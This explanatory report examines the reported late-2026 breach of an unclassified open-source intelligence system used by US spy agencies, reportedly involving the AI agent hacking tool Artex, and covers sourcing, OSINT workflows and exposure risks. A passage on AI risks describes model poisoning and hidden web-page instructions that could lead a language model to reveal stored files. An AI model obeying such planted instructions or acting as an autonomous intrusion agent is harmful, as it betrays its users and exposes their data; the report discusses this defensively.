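# The November 2026 breach of the unclassified open-source intelligence system used by the CIA, ODNI and NGA

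## What happened, and when did it become public?

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified computer network that US intelligence agencies use to draw insights from public and commercial material. The Straits Times also ran the report, as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Most of what the public knows about the breach comes from this report. It named the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) as affected. Its sources said that the breach had exposed some unclassified information but had not put classified material at risk. Some of them believed that the hackers had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in July. Investigators did not yet know who the hackers were. By 4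 December officials had grown more confident that the hackers had links to China, according to *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), an account of a second New York Times report by the Indian news agency IANS.

### The agencies and the terms

The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, much of it from human sources, analyses it for the president and other policymakers, and runs covert operations. ODNI supports the director of national intelligence, a post Congress created in 2004 to oversee and coordinate the US intelligence agencies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director* that Clayton, the director in November 2026, was also becoming acting cyber director just as the breach became public. NGA, part of the Defense Department, uses satellite and aerial imagery to produce maps and assessments of what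 is happening on the ground.

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is intelligence that analysts draw from public or purchasable material such as news, social media, commercial satellite images and data brokers' files. The term is unrelated to open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and copy. Coverage of this breach is confusing because Artex is open-source software and the hackers broke into an open-source intelligence system. The Times gave no official name for the network and at one point called it the spy agencies' "open-source system".

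A classified system is approved to hold information whose disclosure would damage national security. The US government sorts such information into three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) by how grave the damage would be, and keeps the networks that carry it separate from unclassified ones. Unclassified material falls below the lowest level, but much of it is still not public, and an agency may have good reasons not to release it.

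A breach is unauthorised access to a system or its data. An outage is a loss of service, which can result from an attack, a fault or maintenance. The United States had a series of both in November 2026, and they are easy to confuse. The internal classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, went down on 17 November, and flights were grounded nationwide earlier in the month. Officials said that neither was the result of a cyberattack, and they traced the grounding to router maintenance. The intrusions at the Agriculture Department and into an FBI crime database, which news outlets were reporting by 20 November, were breaches. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), a report in the trade publication CyberScoop, lists the NSA among the agencies with recent "intrusions". If that refers to the outage of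 17 November, it conflicts with what officials said about the cause. A CIA official called the break-in at the spy agencies a "disruption", a word that could equally describe an outage.

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out a cyberattack. Confidence in that judgement can range from a suspicion based on a few technical clues to near certainty, so a report of an attribution is of little use unless it states the level of confidence.

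A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce text, including computer code and commands. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using the result of each step to choose the next. Artex runs on such agents, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a 13 November warning to organisations about the tool. The FBI calls them "super intelligence (SI) agents". "Super intelligence" is the bureau's recent term for AI and does not indicate how intelligent the software is.

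### The order of disclosure

The Times published its report, by Dustin Volz, Tyler Pager and Julian E. Barnes, on a Tuesday afternoon, Washington time. The earliest trace of the story is a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), time-stamped 05:26 on 25 November. If that is Beijing time, as seems likely, the Times report was out by 4:26 pm in Washington.

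Other newsrooms quickly confirmed the breach through their own sources. CyberScoop published at 5:01 pm, crediting the Times with the story and citing one source of its own. An Associated Press (AP) report, which SecurityWeek ran as *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026), was up by 5:41 pm. It relied on one person familiar with the incident, and it was not clear to the AP who the hackers were or what information they had compromised. Nextgov, which covers technology in the federal government, followed at 5:46 pm with *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It cited one person who confirmed the breach and a second who said that the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems.

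Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* points out that all this came 11 days after the FBI's warning about Artex. The hackers may already have been inside the system, or already have left it, when the FBI published the warning, so the agencies did not necessarily have 11 days to act on it.

The second Times report appeared on Friday 4 December and covered the breach of the open-source system together with those at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Volz and Barnes wrote it with Glenn Thrush, according to Constantin (2026) in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. In November the Times had reported that investigators did not know who was responsible and that some early signs pointed towards China. It now reported that officials thought hackers tied to China were the most likely culprits. The report gave no new information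 about the severity of the breaches. IANS reports that, as of that evening, none of the agencies had issued a public statement confirming who was responsible.

IANS's fuller account of the Times's December report makes clear that the CIA network it mentions is the same unclassified open-source system. The report's opening, quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026), refers to "sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI", which could suggest that the CIA's network was classified.

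### When the hackers got in

The November Times report, CyberScoop's report and accounts of the December follow-up give no date for the intrusion or its discovery. The Times wrote that the agencies had "recently discovered" the breach, and Xinhua repeated the phrase. "November 2026" is therefore the date of the disclosure, and the break-in itself may have happened earlier.

Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) gives an approximate date, citing The Independent, a British news outlet, for the claim that the CIA was hacked shortly after an attack on the FBI in late November. There is little reason to rely on it. The claim is second-hand, and Inquisitr's newsroom says it produced the story with AI tools. CNN had also reported the FBI breach by the night of 20 November, which leaves very little of "late November" for an attack, its discovery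 and a leak to the press. The FBI breach became news before the CIA breach, so somebody probably mistook the order of the news reports for the order of the attacks.

The known facts place the intrusion roughly between the middle of summer and the third week of November 2026. If the hackers used Artex, they can hardly have broken in before July, when its developer released it, and the FBI dates malicious use of the tool to "at least August 2026". One of the Times's sources said on 24 November that the issue had been resolved, so the agencies must have found the breach at least somewhat before that day. The earlier limit is an inference that depends on Artex having been the tool.

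### Which agencies the breach affected

Some accounts of the breach name two agencies and others name three, mainly because the Times revised its report during the evening of 24 November.

Slashdot's *US Spy Agencies Suffer Breach of Some Unclassified Information* (2026), a post on a technology news site, quotes the early text at length. The early text's first sentence names the CIA and ODNI. A later sentence says that, according to two people, the breach was also believed to have exposed information at other, unnamed government agencies. In the version The Straits Times carried, last modified at 7:24 pm Washington time, the first sentence refers instead to the CIA "and at least two other spy agencies". Further down, the reporters identify these as NGA and ODNI, again citing two people.

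Slashdot published its post at 10:30 pm by the site's own clock, after the other version was last changed, so we can only infer the order of the two texts. The inference is fairly safe because Xinhua's summary, which has the earliest time stamp of any account, also names only the CIA and ODNI, and because reporters are more likely to replace "other agencies" with a name than to do the reverse.

The reporters most likely learned who one of the "other" agencies was between one version and the next. But "other government agencies" could include departments that have nothing to do with intelligence, whereas the revised text mentions only spy agencies. "At least two" also allows for a fourth agency. The Times said the breach "affected" NGA, which does not necessarily mean that it exposed the agency's information. NGA's analysts may only have lost the use of a shared tool for a while.

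Reports from other outlets that afternoon still have the shorter list of agencies. CyberScoop and Nextgov both name the CIA and ODNI in their headlines, and the AP's headline mentions only the CIA. NGA's involvement is less well supported than that of the other two agencies, though these reports are not evidence against it, since a source who confirms a breach at two agencies has not ruled out a third. CyberScoop confirmed the breach for the CIA and ODNI through its own source. The support for NGA's involvement comes from the two people who spoke to the Times and little else except Bureau of AI's summary, which describes the agency as "reportedly affected" without saying who reported it. By December, accounts of the Times follow-up no longer list the agencies, and both IANS and Inquisitr write of a system used by the CIA and other US spy agencies.

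### Who the sources are

Almost everything above comes from anonymous sources. The Times described them as US officials and "other people familiar with the matter", which could include contractors, congressional aides or former employees. It granted them anonymity because the matter was sensitive and not yet public. Some of the specific claims come from only one or two people. Two people named NGA and ODNI, and one of them said the issue had been resolved. Two people said early signs suggested China. "Some" of the sources believed the hackers had used Artex.

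The confirmations from other newsrooms add less than their number suggests, because their sources may overlap. CyberScoop had one source, the AP one and Nextgov two, and outsiders can't tell whether these were four people or as few as two, or whether they had already spoken to the Times. The confirmations do establish that reporters at several newsrooms, each with a reputation to protect, found someone they trusted who said the breach was real.

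The agencies' press offices said very little. The CIA declined to comment to the Times and CyberScoop. It also declined to comment to CNN, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), although on the same day an unnamed CIA official acknowledged a disruption to an unclassified network to the Washington Examiner. Officials in Washington often speak anonymously while their agency formally declines to comment. Similarly, an unnamed ODNI official gave the Times a short statement about critical capabilities, while the office did not immediately respond to CyberScoop. NGA did not respond to the Times.

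The agencies confirmed less than some of the coverage suggests. In his CyberScoop article, Starks attributes the confirmation to a single unnamed source, although CyberScoop's one-line description of the article for search engines has the CIA and ODNI confirming the breach. The Times report of November quotes two officials by name, President Donald Trump and Clayton, but both were answering questions about the FBI database, on 21 and 22 November, before the breach of the spy agencies' system was public.

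## What does a shared open-source intelligence system do?

Public reports describe the breached system only briefly. People familiar with the matter told the Times that the intrusions affected "an open-source intelligence analysis system", which the newspaper described as a computer network used to look for intelligence insights in public, unclassified material. The Times report, which The Straits Times carried, and the AP's report both list the usual kinds of open-source material. These lists describe open-source intelligence in general, and neither newsroom reported that this system held every kind of data listed.

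The Times, the AP and CyberScoop did not name the system or report whether a contractor built or ran it, how many people used it or how much data it held. The description was no more specific on 4 December, judging by Inquisitr's summary of the second Times report.

It is also unclear which agency owns the system. The AP called it a "CIA system" in its headline, while Backus and Miller (2026), in the Newsweek article *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, wrote more cautiously of a system that the CIA uses. The CIA is the most likely owner because it manages open-source work for all the US intelligence agencies, but it has not confirmed that it owns the system.

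### From raw data to an assessment

Official documents explain how the agencies do open-source intelligence work in general. The main one is *The INT of First Resort*, a joint ODNI and CIA strategy for 2024 to 2026. ("INT" is the agencies' shorthand for a type of intelligence, as in OSINT.) The two agencies published it on 8 March 2024, according to CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024). The Record's *ODNI releases new open-source intelligence strategy with limited details* put the public text at six pages. Most of it consists of goals, so it is better evidence of what the agencies wanted to build than of what they had running by November 2026.

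Under the strategy's definition, OSINT must address "specific intelligence priorities, requirements, or gaps". A newspaper article therefore becomes intelligence only when an analyst uses it to help answer a question the government has asked.

Once an agency has a question, it collects data. ODNI divides this data into publicly available information, which anyone can read or download, and commercially available information, which the agencies buy. Software can gather much of the public information automatically. Buying data takes longer because the agency has to find a vendor, agree on a licence and check that the law and its privacy rules allow the purchase.

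No single analyst could read most of what comes in, because there is too much of it and it is in dozens of languages. The CIA uses AI to translate and transcribe material and to pick out the few items that deserve a person's attention, according to a paper published by the Aspen Institute (2024). Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that the agency processes huge amounts of foreign-language content, including video. The material also needs an index. ODNI's strategy calls for common standards for tagging data, so that an analyst at one agency can find a file that another agency has bought.

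Analysts then search the collection and, increasingly, ask a language model to summarise what they find. The best-known tool is Osiris, which the CIA's open-source division developed. In 2023 the division's director, Randy Nixon, described plans for a tool that would let analysts see the original source of each piece of information and ask a chatbot questions, Executive Gov reported, citing Bloomberg. The CIA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies would be able to use it. By May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, according to Fortune (2024). It ran on unclassified public and commercial data, wrote annotated summaries and answered follow-up questions.

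Osiris is an obvious candidate for the breached system, but the evidence is weak. It comes from the CIA, handles unclassified material and serves many agencies, but any shared open-source system would have much the same features. The Times, the AP and CyberScoop did not mention Osiris in their reports of the breach. The CIA may also have similar tools that it has not made public. When Fortune asked Mulchandani whether Osiris was the agency's only large-scale use of a language model, he said it was the only one "we have disclosed publicly".

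In the last step, the results go to analysts. According to the AP, open-source information can give them significant insight, either alone or combined with intelligence from classified spying programmes. ODNI calls combining the two "all-source analysis".

### An example: a new pier

Suppose a foreign government is building a long pier at a commercial port, and US policymakers want to know whether its navy will use the pier. The example is invented, but it involves ordinary kinds of data.

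The analyst might begin by checking whether another agency has already bought satellite images of the port. If one has, there may be two years of pictures available at no extra cost. The analyst also wants to know which ships have called there. International rules require most large ships to broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio. Companies collect these signals with coastal receivers and satellites and sell the records. The analyst can also use free sources: local newspapers, videos that construction workers have posted online, and the port authority's requests for bids.

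These items are labelled in different ways. A satellite image has coordinates, a ship record has an identification number, and a newspaper article has the port's name in the local script, a name that may have three or four English spellings. Software translates the article, transcribes the speech in the videos and tags everything with the same place name and a date. If it does this badly, a search for the port will find the images and miss the articles.

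With everything on one timeline, the analyst can compare the sources. The images show dredgers at work in March and a 300-metre pier by September. The ship records show the dredgers had come straight from a job at a naval base. A local newspaper quotes the harbour master, who says the pier is for container ships, but the September images show no cranes and no space to stack containers.

A language model could summarise several hundred articles about the port in about a minute. It could also confuse the pier with another project nearby, or give a completion date that appears in none of the articles. ODNI and the CIA list inaccuracies and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the risks of using AI for this work. Mulchandani has compared such models to a "crazy, drunk friend", who may be insightful but is not reliable. The analyst therefore has to open the original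 articles, so a summary without links to them would be of little use.

The data can mislead even without AI. Warships do not have to broadcast their positions, and a merchant captain can switch off the transmitter or send a false location. Ten newspapers that agree about the purpose of the pier may all have copied one press release from the ministry. At this point the analyst can be confident about the pier's length, can make a fair estimate of when it will be finished, and has reason to suspect who will use it.

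Secret sources may settle the last point. On a classified network, an analyst could put the open-source findings next to an intercepted conversation between naval officers or a report from an agent in the defence ministry. The analyst can also use the open material to check the secret material. If the agent claims that a destroyer docked at the pier in June, but the June images show only a row of piles, the agent is wrong or lying.

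Open-source work can also free secret sources for other jobs. ODNI wants agencies to coordinate so that they do not use their "most sensitive collection capabilities" on things they could learn from open material. If a commercial satellite already passes over the port, agencies do not need a spy satellite to measure the pier every week. They can save the spy satellite for when the commercial images show something odd.

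### Who runs open-source work

The US government has done this work since 1941, when it set up what Nixon called the Foreign Broadcast Intelligence Service. Nixon told Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, that the service's job was to read and translate newspapers and listen to the radio. It later added television, social media and commercial data sets as sources. The organisation became the Open Source Center and in 2015 took its present name, the Open Source Enterprise, according to *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015), a post by the Federation of American Scientists.

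That post also shows how little of this work reaches the public. The CIA had a policy of not disclosing the centre's unclassified products, and the writer had urged, without success, that the director of national intelligence order the agency to release as many of them as possible. Although open-source intelligence draws on openly available material, the agencies may want to keep their analysis and their choice of subjects private.

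The Open Source Enterprise does most of the country's open-source intelligence work and has moved repeatedly within the CIA and ODNI, according to *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2024 it was part of the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation, according to Chartable's podcast listing *Inside the IC's new open source intelligence strategy*.

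No single agency is in charge of open-source intelligence (OSINT). Each of the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community (IC) does some open-source work, and several offices coordinate it. The director of the CIA is the "functional manager" for OSINT, the official responsible for guiding it across all the agencies. The director delegates the daily work to the head of the Open Source Enterprise. ODNI has an "OSINT executive", who helps define what each agency does and keep the intelligence agencies in step with the Defense Department. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the armed forces, leads OSINT within that department. It works through the Defense Open Source Council, which sets standards and tracks progress, according to the DIA's *Defense OSINT Strategy 2024–2028*.

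NGA's director is the functional manager for geospatial intelligence, which covers maps and imagery. Images that private companies take and offer for sale fall within that field and also meet ODNI's definition of open-source material. An analyst studying a port will want those images in the same place as the shipping data and the news. This would be a good reason for NGA to use a shared open-source system, though the officials who named NGA as affected by the breach did not explain its connection to the network.

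The CIA and ODNI thus have formal responsibility for open-source work across the intelligence community, and NGA has it for imagery, so it is not surprising that all three use one network. The reports of the breach do not mention DIA, though it might be expected to use the network for the same reason.

Some of this may have changed since 2024. The officials who signed the strategy, Avril Haines for ODNI and William Burns for the CIA, no longer run those agencies, and the strategy provides for a yearly review. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, July 2026) reported that DIA had expanded its AI and open-source work to support intelligence on cyber threats and to help analysts with growing volumes of data.

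### Why the agencies share tools and data

The simplest reason to share a system is to save money. If the CIA, NGA and FBI each buy the same shipping records, the government pays three times for one product. ODNI wants the agencies to coordinate their purchases, list public and commercial data in a central catalogue and regularly review how much each purchase is used. Under the strategy, staff at every intelligence agency should be able to find out what the others have acquired, subject to security rules.

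Under this plan, which calls acquisition "distributed", the agencies would still do their own buying. Complete centralisation would be difficult because a vendor's licence may cover only one agency, and some departments want the same data for purposes other than intelligence. The FBI, for example, investigates crimes as well as spies, under different legal limits. ODNI's strategy acknowledges the problem for such "multi-mission" departments but doesn't work out a solution in its public text.

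Tools are also expensive, and smaller agencies could hardly afford to build their own. ODNI and the CIA planned "common OSINT platforms" where analysts from different agencies could use shared data and software. They also wanted to deliver open-source reports to parts of the government outside the intelligence community. Some sharing was already routine. The CIA collects open-source material for agencies across the intelligence community, according to a June 2024 MeriTalk report on a talk by Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI innovation.

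Another motive was to get people to use the material. Spy agencies have traditionally preferred secrets, as Federal News Network observed in its coverage of the strategy, and the phrase "INT of first resort" was an admission of that. An analyst who has to request a file from another agency and wait for it may not bother. *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, an article in the CIA's journal, covers ideas that included an automated feed of open-source reports, "a Drudge Report for the IC", after the news website that mostly links to other outlets' stories.

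### The security cost

The agencies can't cut an open-source system off from the public internet as they can a classified network, because much of its data comes from the internet. Ben Bernstein, who manages cybersecurity advisers at the security company Huntress, told CyberScoop by email that such networks are "tough to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet". He was giving an outside expert's opinion about systems of this type, and nothing in his comment suggests inside knowledge of the one that the hackers entered.

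A system can be "open to the internet" in more than one way, and some ways make it easier to attack. Some systems only make outgoing connections, to download web pages or a vendor's latest files. Others also accept connections from outside, for instance through a login page, which an attacker anywhere can probe for weaknesses or try to get past with stolen passwords. A firewall can block connections that begin outside while still letting an open-source intelligence system download what it needs.

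Downloading has its own dangers, though. The software has to open documents, images and videos made by strangers, and a flaw in the code that reads a PDF may let a specially prepared file take control of the machine. Analysts also visit websites run by hostile governments. A hacker who has broken into a data vendor could slip malicious files into a feed that the agencies trust. Engineers can limit the damage by downloading files on separate, disposable machines and passing only cleaned files to the main system, but each barrier slows the work. On 24 November Backus and Miller reported that it was unclear how the attackers had carried out the breach, so it is not known whether any of these routes played a part.

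AI tools add further risks. Fortune's article on the agencies' use of AI warned that adversaries could steal the models or "poison" them, which means corrupting what they learn. Attackers can also exploit a known weakness of language models by hiding instructions in a web page, which a model reading the page may follow as if they came from its user. If the model can also search an agency's stored files, those instructions might lead it to reveal some of their contents. The reports on the breach give no sign that the hackers exploited this weakness.

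The ODNI and CIA strategy urges the agencies to test new capabilities on unclassified systems because these "present fewer risks and barriers than classified networks". This is a sensible way to protect secrets, since a faulty tool on an unclassified network cannot leak classified files that are stored elsewhere. But it also puts the newest and least proven software on the networks most exposed to the internet. The public strategy discusses false information, AI errors and privacy, and briefly mentions security requirements, but it does not discuss what would happen if hackers broke into a shared platform. This omission does not show that the agencies overlooked the danger, since a short public document would be unlikely to include their defensive plans.

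Each agency that joins a shared system increases its exposure by adding users, accounts and connections to other networks. A stolen password from the least careful agency may be enough to get in, and security staff at the other agencies may have no say in how that agency protects its accounts. How far an intruder can go depends on the system's design. If each agency's searches and files are kept in a separate compartment, one stolen account may expose only one agency's work, but an administrator's account or a flaw in the software that enforces the compartments could expose every agency's. Shutting the system down to remove intruders also interrupts the work of every agency that relies on it.

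Separate systems would have security problems too. All 18 organisations would need their own teams to install updates and watch for intruders, and the smaller agencies would probably do this less well. Hackers could also steal the same sensitive commercial data from more places. A single system with a good security team could be harder to break into than any of the 18, though a break-in would do more damage. Which arrangement is safer depends on how well the agencies defend and divide the shared system, and they have not published that information.

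The reported facts are consistent with one intrusion affecting several agencies. The Times named three agencies and described one analysis system, and the simplest explanation is that all three used it. However, The Times also wrote of "intrusions" in the plural and of unauthorised access to "at least one government system", so the hackers may have entered the same network more than once or moved from it into another.

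## What information was exposed, and how much could it reveal?

The public knows very little about what the hackers could see. Neither the Times (as carried by The Straits Times) nor the AP (as carried by SecurityWeek) could say which unclassified information the breach had exposed.

The only indication of scale came from the source who told Starks at CyberScoop that afternoon that the exposure was limited. That might mean the hackers reached few files, had access only briefly, or reached only material of little interest. The source also referred to "our classified networks", which suggests a government employee, who would have an obvious reason to play down a breach.

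Later coverage contains no count of records and no description of the data. On 4 December the Times still found it unclear how significant the breaches were, according to Constantin. Bureau of AI, which keeps a log of AI incidents, lists "what, if anything, was stolen" among the unknowns.

Data is exposed if an intruder could have read it, accessed if the intruder opened it, and stolen if the intruder took a copy. Suppose a hacker gets an administrator's password to a database of ten million records, opens 2,000 of them and downloads 500. Ten million records were exposed and 500 were stolen, and a headline could accurately give either number. Investigators work out what was accessed or stolen mostly from logs, which record which account opened which file and how much data left the network. If the logs are missing, or the hacker could have deleted them, investigators may have to assume that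 the hacker copied everything within reach.

The Times wrote that the breach had "exposed" information. The AP wrote of what the hackers had "compromised", which could mean exposed, accessed or stolen. Neither reported whether the hackers had stolen anything. It is also not known whether they changed or planted data, which could mislead analysts even if no data left the network.

### What the hackers could have found

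No agency has published a list of what the system held, so what follows is inference from the work such a system does.

Most of the exposed material was probably public content such as news articles, broadcasts and social media posts. A foreign intelligence service would gain almost nothing by reading these, since it can find them online. It might, however, learn which subjects interest US agencies from what the system collected. If the system had translated every issue of one provincial newspaper since March, for example, US agencies were presumably interested in that province. Copies of posts that people have since deleted could also be useful, because those people may not know that a copy survives.

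The commercial data is harder to judge, partly because it is so varied. In a report for ODNI (2022), a panel of outside advisers described a market in credit histories, insurance claims, criminal records, incomes and shopping habits. One of the panel's examples, LexisNexis, advertised more than 84 billion records from over 10,000 sources. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said in a podcast interview quoted by The Record that if the agency had collected some of this information by traditional intelligence methods, "we'd keep it in a safe".

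But a foreign service could get the data without breaking into a CIA system. It could buy the data through a front company or hack the broker, as the panel noted, citing research from Duke University. Hackers who copied the data from the agencies' system would save some money and avoid the risk of being caught buying it. The exception is data that vendors tailor for governments and sell to nobody else. If the system had any, those would be the commercial files most worth stealing. The panel left such products out of its study.

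Phone location records would do the most harm to the people in them if exposed, but none of the reports on the November breach mentions location data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it was funding another agency's purchases of location data from smartphones around the world. It kept the American data in a separate database. Staff needed approval from lawyers, compliance officials and senior leaders to search it, and had received that approval five times in two and a half years. Those rules would not stop a hacker who got into such a database, but an agency that guards the data this closely might well keep it off a shared system.

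The system probably also stored analysts' searches, alerts, saved folders and draft notes. If it included a chatbot, as the CIA's Osiris tool does, it may also have stored the questions analysts asked. These could reveal more than ordinary searches, because people tend to tell a chatbot what they want and why, rather than typing a few keywords.

The system must have had user accounts, with names or pseudonyms, scrambled passwords and probably work email addresses. A foreign service could use these to send analysts convincing fake emails, or try any passwords it unscrambled on other accounts. It could also look the analysts up in data sold by brokers. The Duke researchers surveyed ten large data brokers and found that three advertised data that could identify US military personnel. ODNI's panel repeated the finding but cautioned that it had not necessarily checked such examples with the agencies.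 The damage would be greatest for any user whose work for the CIA is secret, but it is not known whether the system had such users or listed them under their real names.

### Is the value in the data or in the searches?

In his email to CyberScoop, Ben Bernstein of Huntress also made the best-known case for taking the breach seriously, writing that "calling this 'unclassified' doesn't make it harmless." He conceded that the raw material "isn't a state secret", since it consists of sources such as news, satellite images and paid data feeds. But he thought an adversary would value seeing what the CIA and ODNI do with it. Without opening a classified file, anyone who can see what analysts search for and which topics they track gets a good picture of US intelligence priorities and blind spots.

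Bernstein did not claim to know that the hackers had this kind of access.

Two cases in the report by ODNI's panel support his reasoning, although they come from other agencies and systems. Intelligence analysts at the Department of Homeland Security used Web of Science, a subscription index of academic papers, to filter publications by funding source, affiliation and co-author. They identified foreign researchers studying in the United States who had previously unknown ties to their home country's military. Any university library can subscribe to the index, so a foreign government would gain little from stealing a copy. It would gain much more from the analysts' saved searches, because it could learn which researchers the United States had identified and which details to leave out of future papers.

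In the other case, NSA analysts were looking for servers that hackers controlled through Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals and spies often misuse. The analysts used commercial data and intercepted communications to find a pattern in how someone had registered a group of internet domains. A second pattern, in web addresses, led them to another 49 internet addresses. Anyone could buy the individual registration records, but the analysts had discovered the patterns themselves, and hackers who learned of those patterns would stop following them.

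Bernstein's claim about priorities is stronger than his claim about blind spots. If analysts run 300 searches on a port, they are interested in it, but a lack of searches could mean either that they overlooked the port or that secret sources already cover it well. An adversary who assumed they had overlooked it could make a serious mistake. Many of the priorities are also already public. ODNI publishes an annual threat assessment, and the CIA's interest in China's navy is well known. The searches could add detail, such as which shipyard, company or official analysts are studying.

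The case against Bernstein is that most of what the system held is available to everyone. ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) acknowledges that adversaries often have access to "the very same information". On this view, copied news articles and shipping records would be worth roughly what the subscriptions cost. Some of what agencies buy is also publicly listed. The panel found contracts or proposals on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, including one between the FBI and ZeroFox for social media alerts and another between the Coast Guard and Babel Street for collecting and translating open-source data.

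The agencies may also have kept their most sensitive work elsewhere. The panel wrote that the agencies use commercial data to plan clandestine operations and to develop cover, the false identities that officers work under. It described this work as "tightly held" and subject to very restrictive access rules, so it is unlikely to have been on a network that several agencies share.

The two sides agree about the raw data but disagree about the breach because they assume the hackers reached different parts of the system. It is unclear whether the hackers reached the records of what analysts searched for and saved. The breach was probably a minor loss if they reached only the stored articles and data feeds. But if they read months of searches with names and dates attached, Bernstein is right and "limited" was a poor description. The agencies may already know from their logs what the hackers reached.

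### How harmless records become revealing

The Times noted that vendors' data can be highly revealing, especially in combination with other data. A small invented example shows why.

Suppose a broker sells the movements of a million phones in one city, without names. Fifty of the phones are in a particular apartment building at night, and 400 are in a particular office during the working day. If people's homes had nothing to do with their workplaces, the expected number of phones in both groups would be 50 × 400 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.02, so a match by chance is unlikely. Property records show that a woman owns an apartment in the building, and her profile on a networking site lists the office as her workplace. If exactly one phone fits both places, it is very probably hers, though it could belong to a neighbour who works there too. Her name can then be linked to the phone's other movements, such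 as visits to a clinic on Tuesdays.

The property record and the profile were public, and the phone data was anonymous. A stranger would not have learned about the clinic from any one of them.

The New York Times reported in December 2019 that its journalists had obtained more than 50 billion location points from the phones of over 12 million people in the United States. With help from public information, the journalists began identifying people within minutes, and they followed President Trump's movements through a Secret Service agent's phone. ODNI's panel cites the investigation as evidence that people can often be identified from "anonymous" data.

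The panel concluded from cases like this that the public availability of information is "no longer a good proxy" for its sensitivity. It pointed out that police generally need a warrant to get one person's long-term location history from a phone company, even though the same type of information about millions of Americans is openly for sale. In its 2024 statement, ODNI accepted that data people often regard as not especially sensitive can raise serious privacy concerns when combined, and that AI tools make combining it easier.

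Searches also reveal more in combination. The analyst in the earlier example, who is trying to find out whether a foreign navy will use a new pier, looks up the port, then the dredging company, then the naval base where the dredgers worked before. A foreign official who saw only one of these searches would learn almost nothing, but all three together show that the United States suspects the pier is military, and why. The search dates could be more damaging. If she first searched for the port on the morning after the navy's commanders approved the project in a closed meeting, the foreign government may suspect that someone at the meeting leaked the decision. The timing could be a coincidence, but counter-intelligence officers would want to investigate.

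Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something damaging that none of them reveals alone. In principle, then, such a collection should not have been on an unclassified network. But officials have to notice the collection before they can classify it. A search log builds up automatically, and nobody may ever review it to see what the searches reveal together.

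What the agencies do with the data can evidently be more sensitive than the data itself. The panel's report concerns data that anyone can buy, yet it carried "secret" markings, and parts of it remained blacked out in the declassified version discussed in ODNI's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023).

### The Office of Personnel Management breach

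Hackers have done serious damage with unclassified records before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then handled most federal background checks, found that hackers had copied files from its unclassified network. On 4 June it announced that they had taken the personnel records of about 4 million current and former federal employees. On 9 July it announced a second, worse theft, of background-check records covering 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a check and the other 1.8 million were mostly their spouses and partners. In September OPM raised its count of stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

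People who need a security clearance fill in Standard Form 86, which is more than 100 pages long and asks about relatives, foreign friends, debts, drug use and mental health. The completed form is not classified, though few documents would be more useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to recruit or blackmail.

The stolen OPM files could even expose people who were not in them. OPM held files on State Department employees but generally not on CIA officers, because the CIA runs its own background checks. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. Officials feared that China, the leading suspect in the theft, could compare the State Department files with a list of embassy staff and identify anyone without a file as a possible CIA officer.

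OPM held confidential facts about the government's own people that no broker could have sold, whereas an open-source system mostly holds information about the rest of the world. Probably only its accounts and search records concern the agencies' staff. Osiris had thousands of users in 2024. If the breached system was of similar size, its account list would be thousands of times shorter than OPM's files, and it would have no reason to include anyone's debts or medical history. A record of what analysts were tracking in the autumn of 2026 will also lose much of its value within a few years, while a fingerprint remains useful for life.

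OPM also confirmed that the hackers had taken the files, which nobody has confirmed in the present case. But its first public count of the people affected was less than a fifth of the final total of 22.1 million, and OPM took five weeks to correct it. CyberScoop's source called the exposure in this breach limited on the day the news broke.

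## What did officials say about classified systems, and what supports it?

On 24 November several people, some of them officials, told reporters anonymously that the hackers had not reached anything classified. The reports include no technical evidence for this, but it is probably true, mainly because of how the government builds its classified networks. The sources' claims differed, though, and some are easy to overinterpret.

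The most direct statement came from an unnamed CIA official, who told the Washington Examiner that there had been "a disruption to an unclassified network" and added, "No classified systems were impacted, and the issue has been resolved." Inquisitr quotes this statement and credits it to the Examiner's article, *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026). The article's own one-line summary includes only the claim that the breach "did not result in a classified leak". The Examiner published the article at 4:07 pm Washington time, before Xinhua's summary, and updated it at 4:32 pm. The Times story must therefore have been out by 4:07 pm, not just by 4:26 pm.

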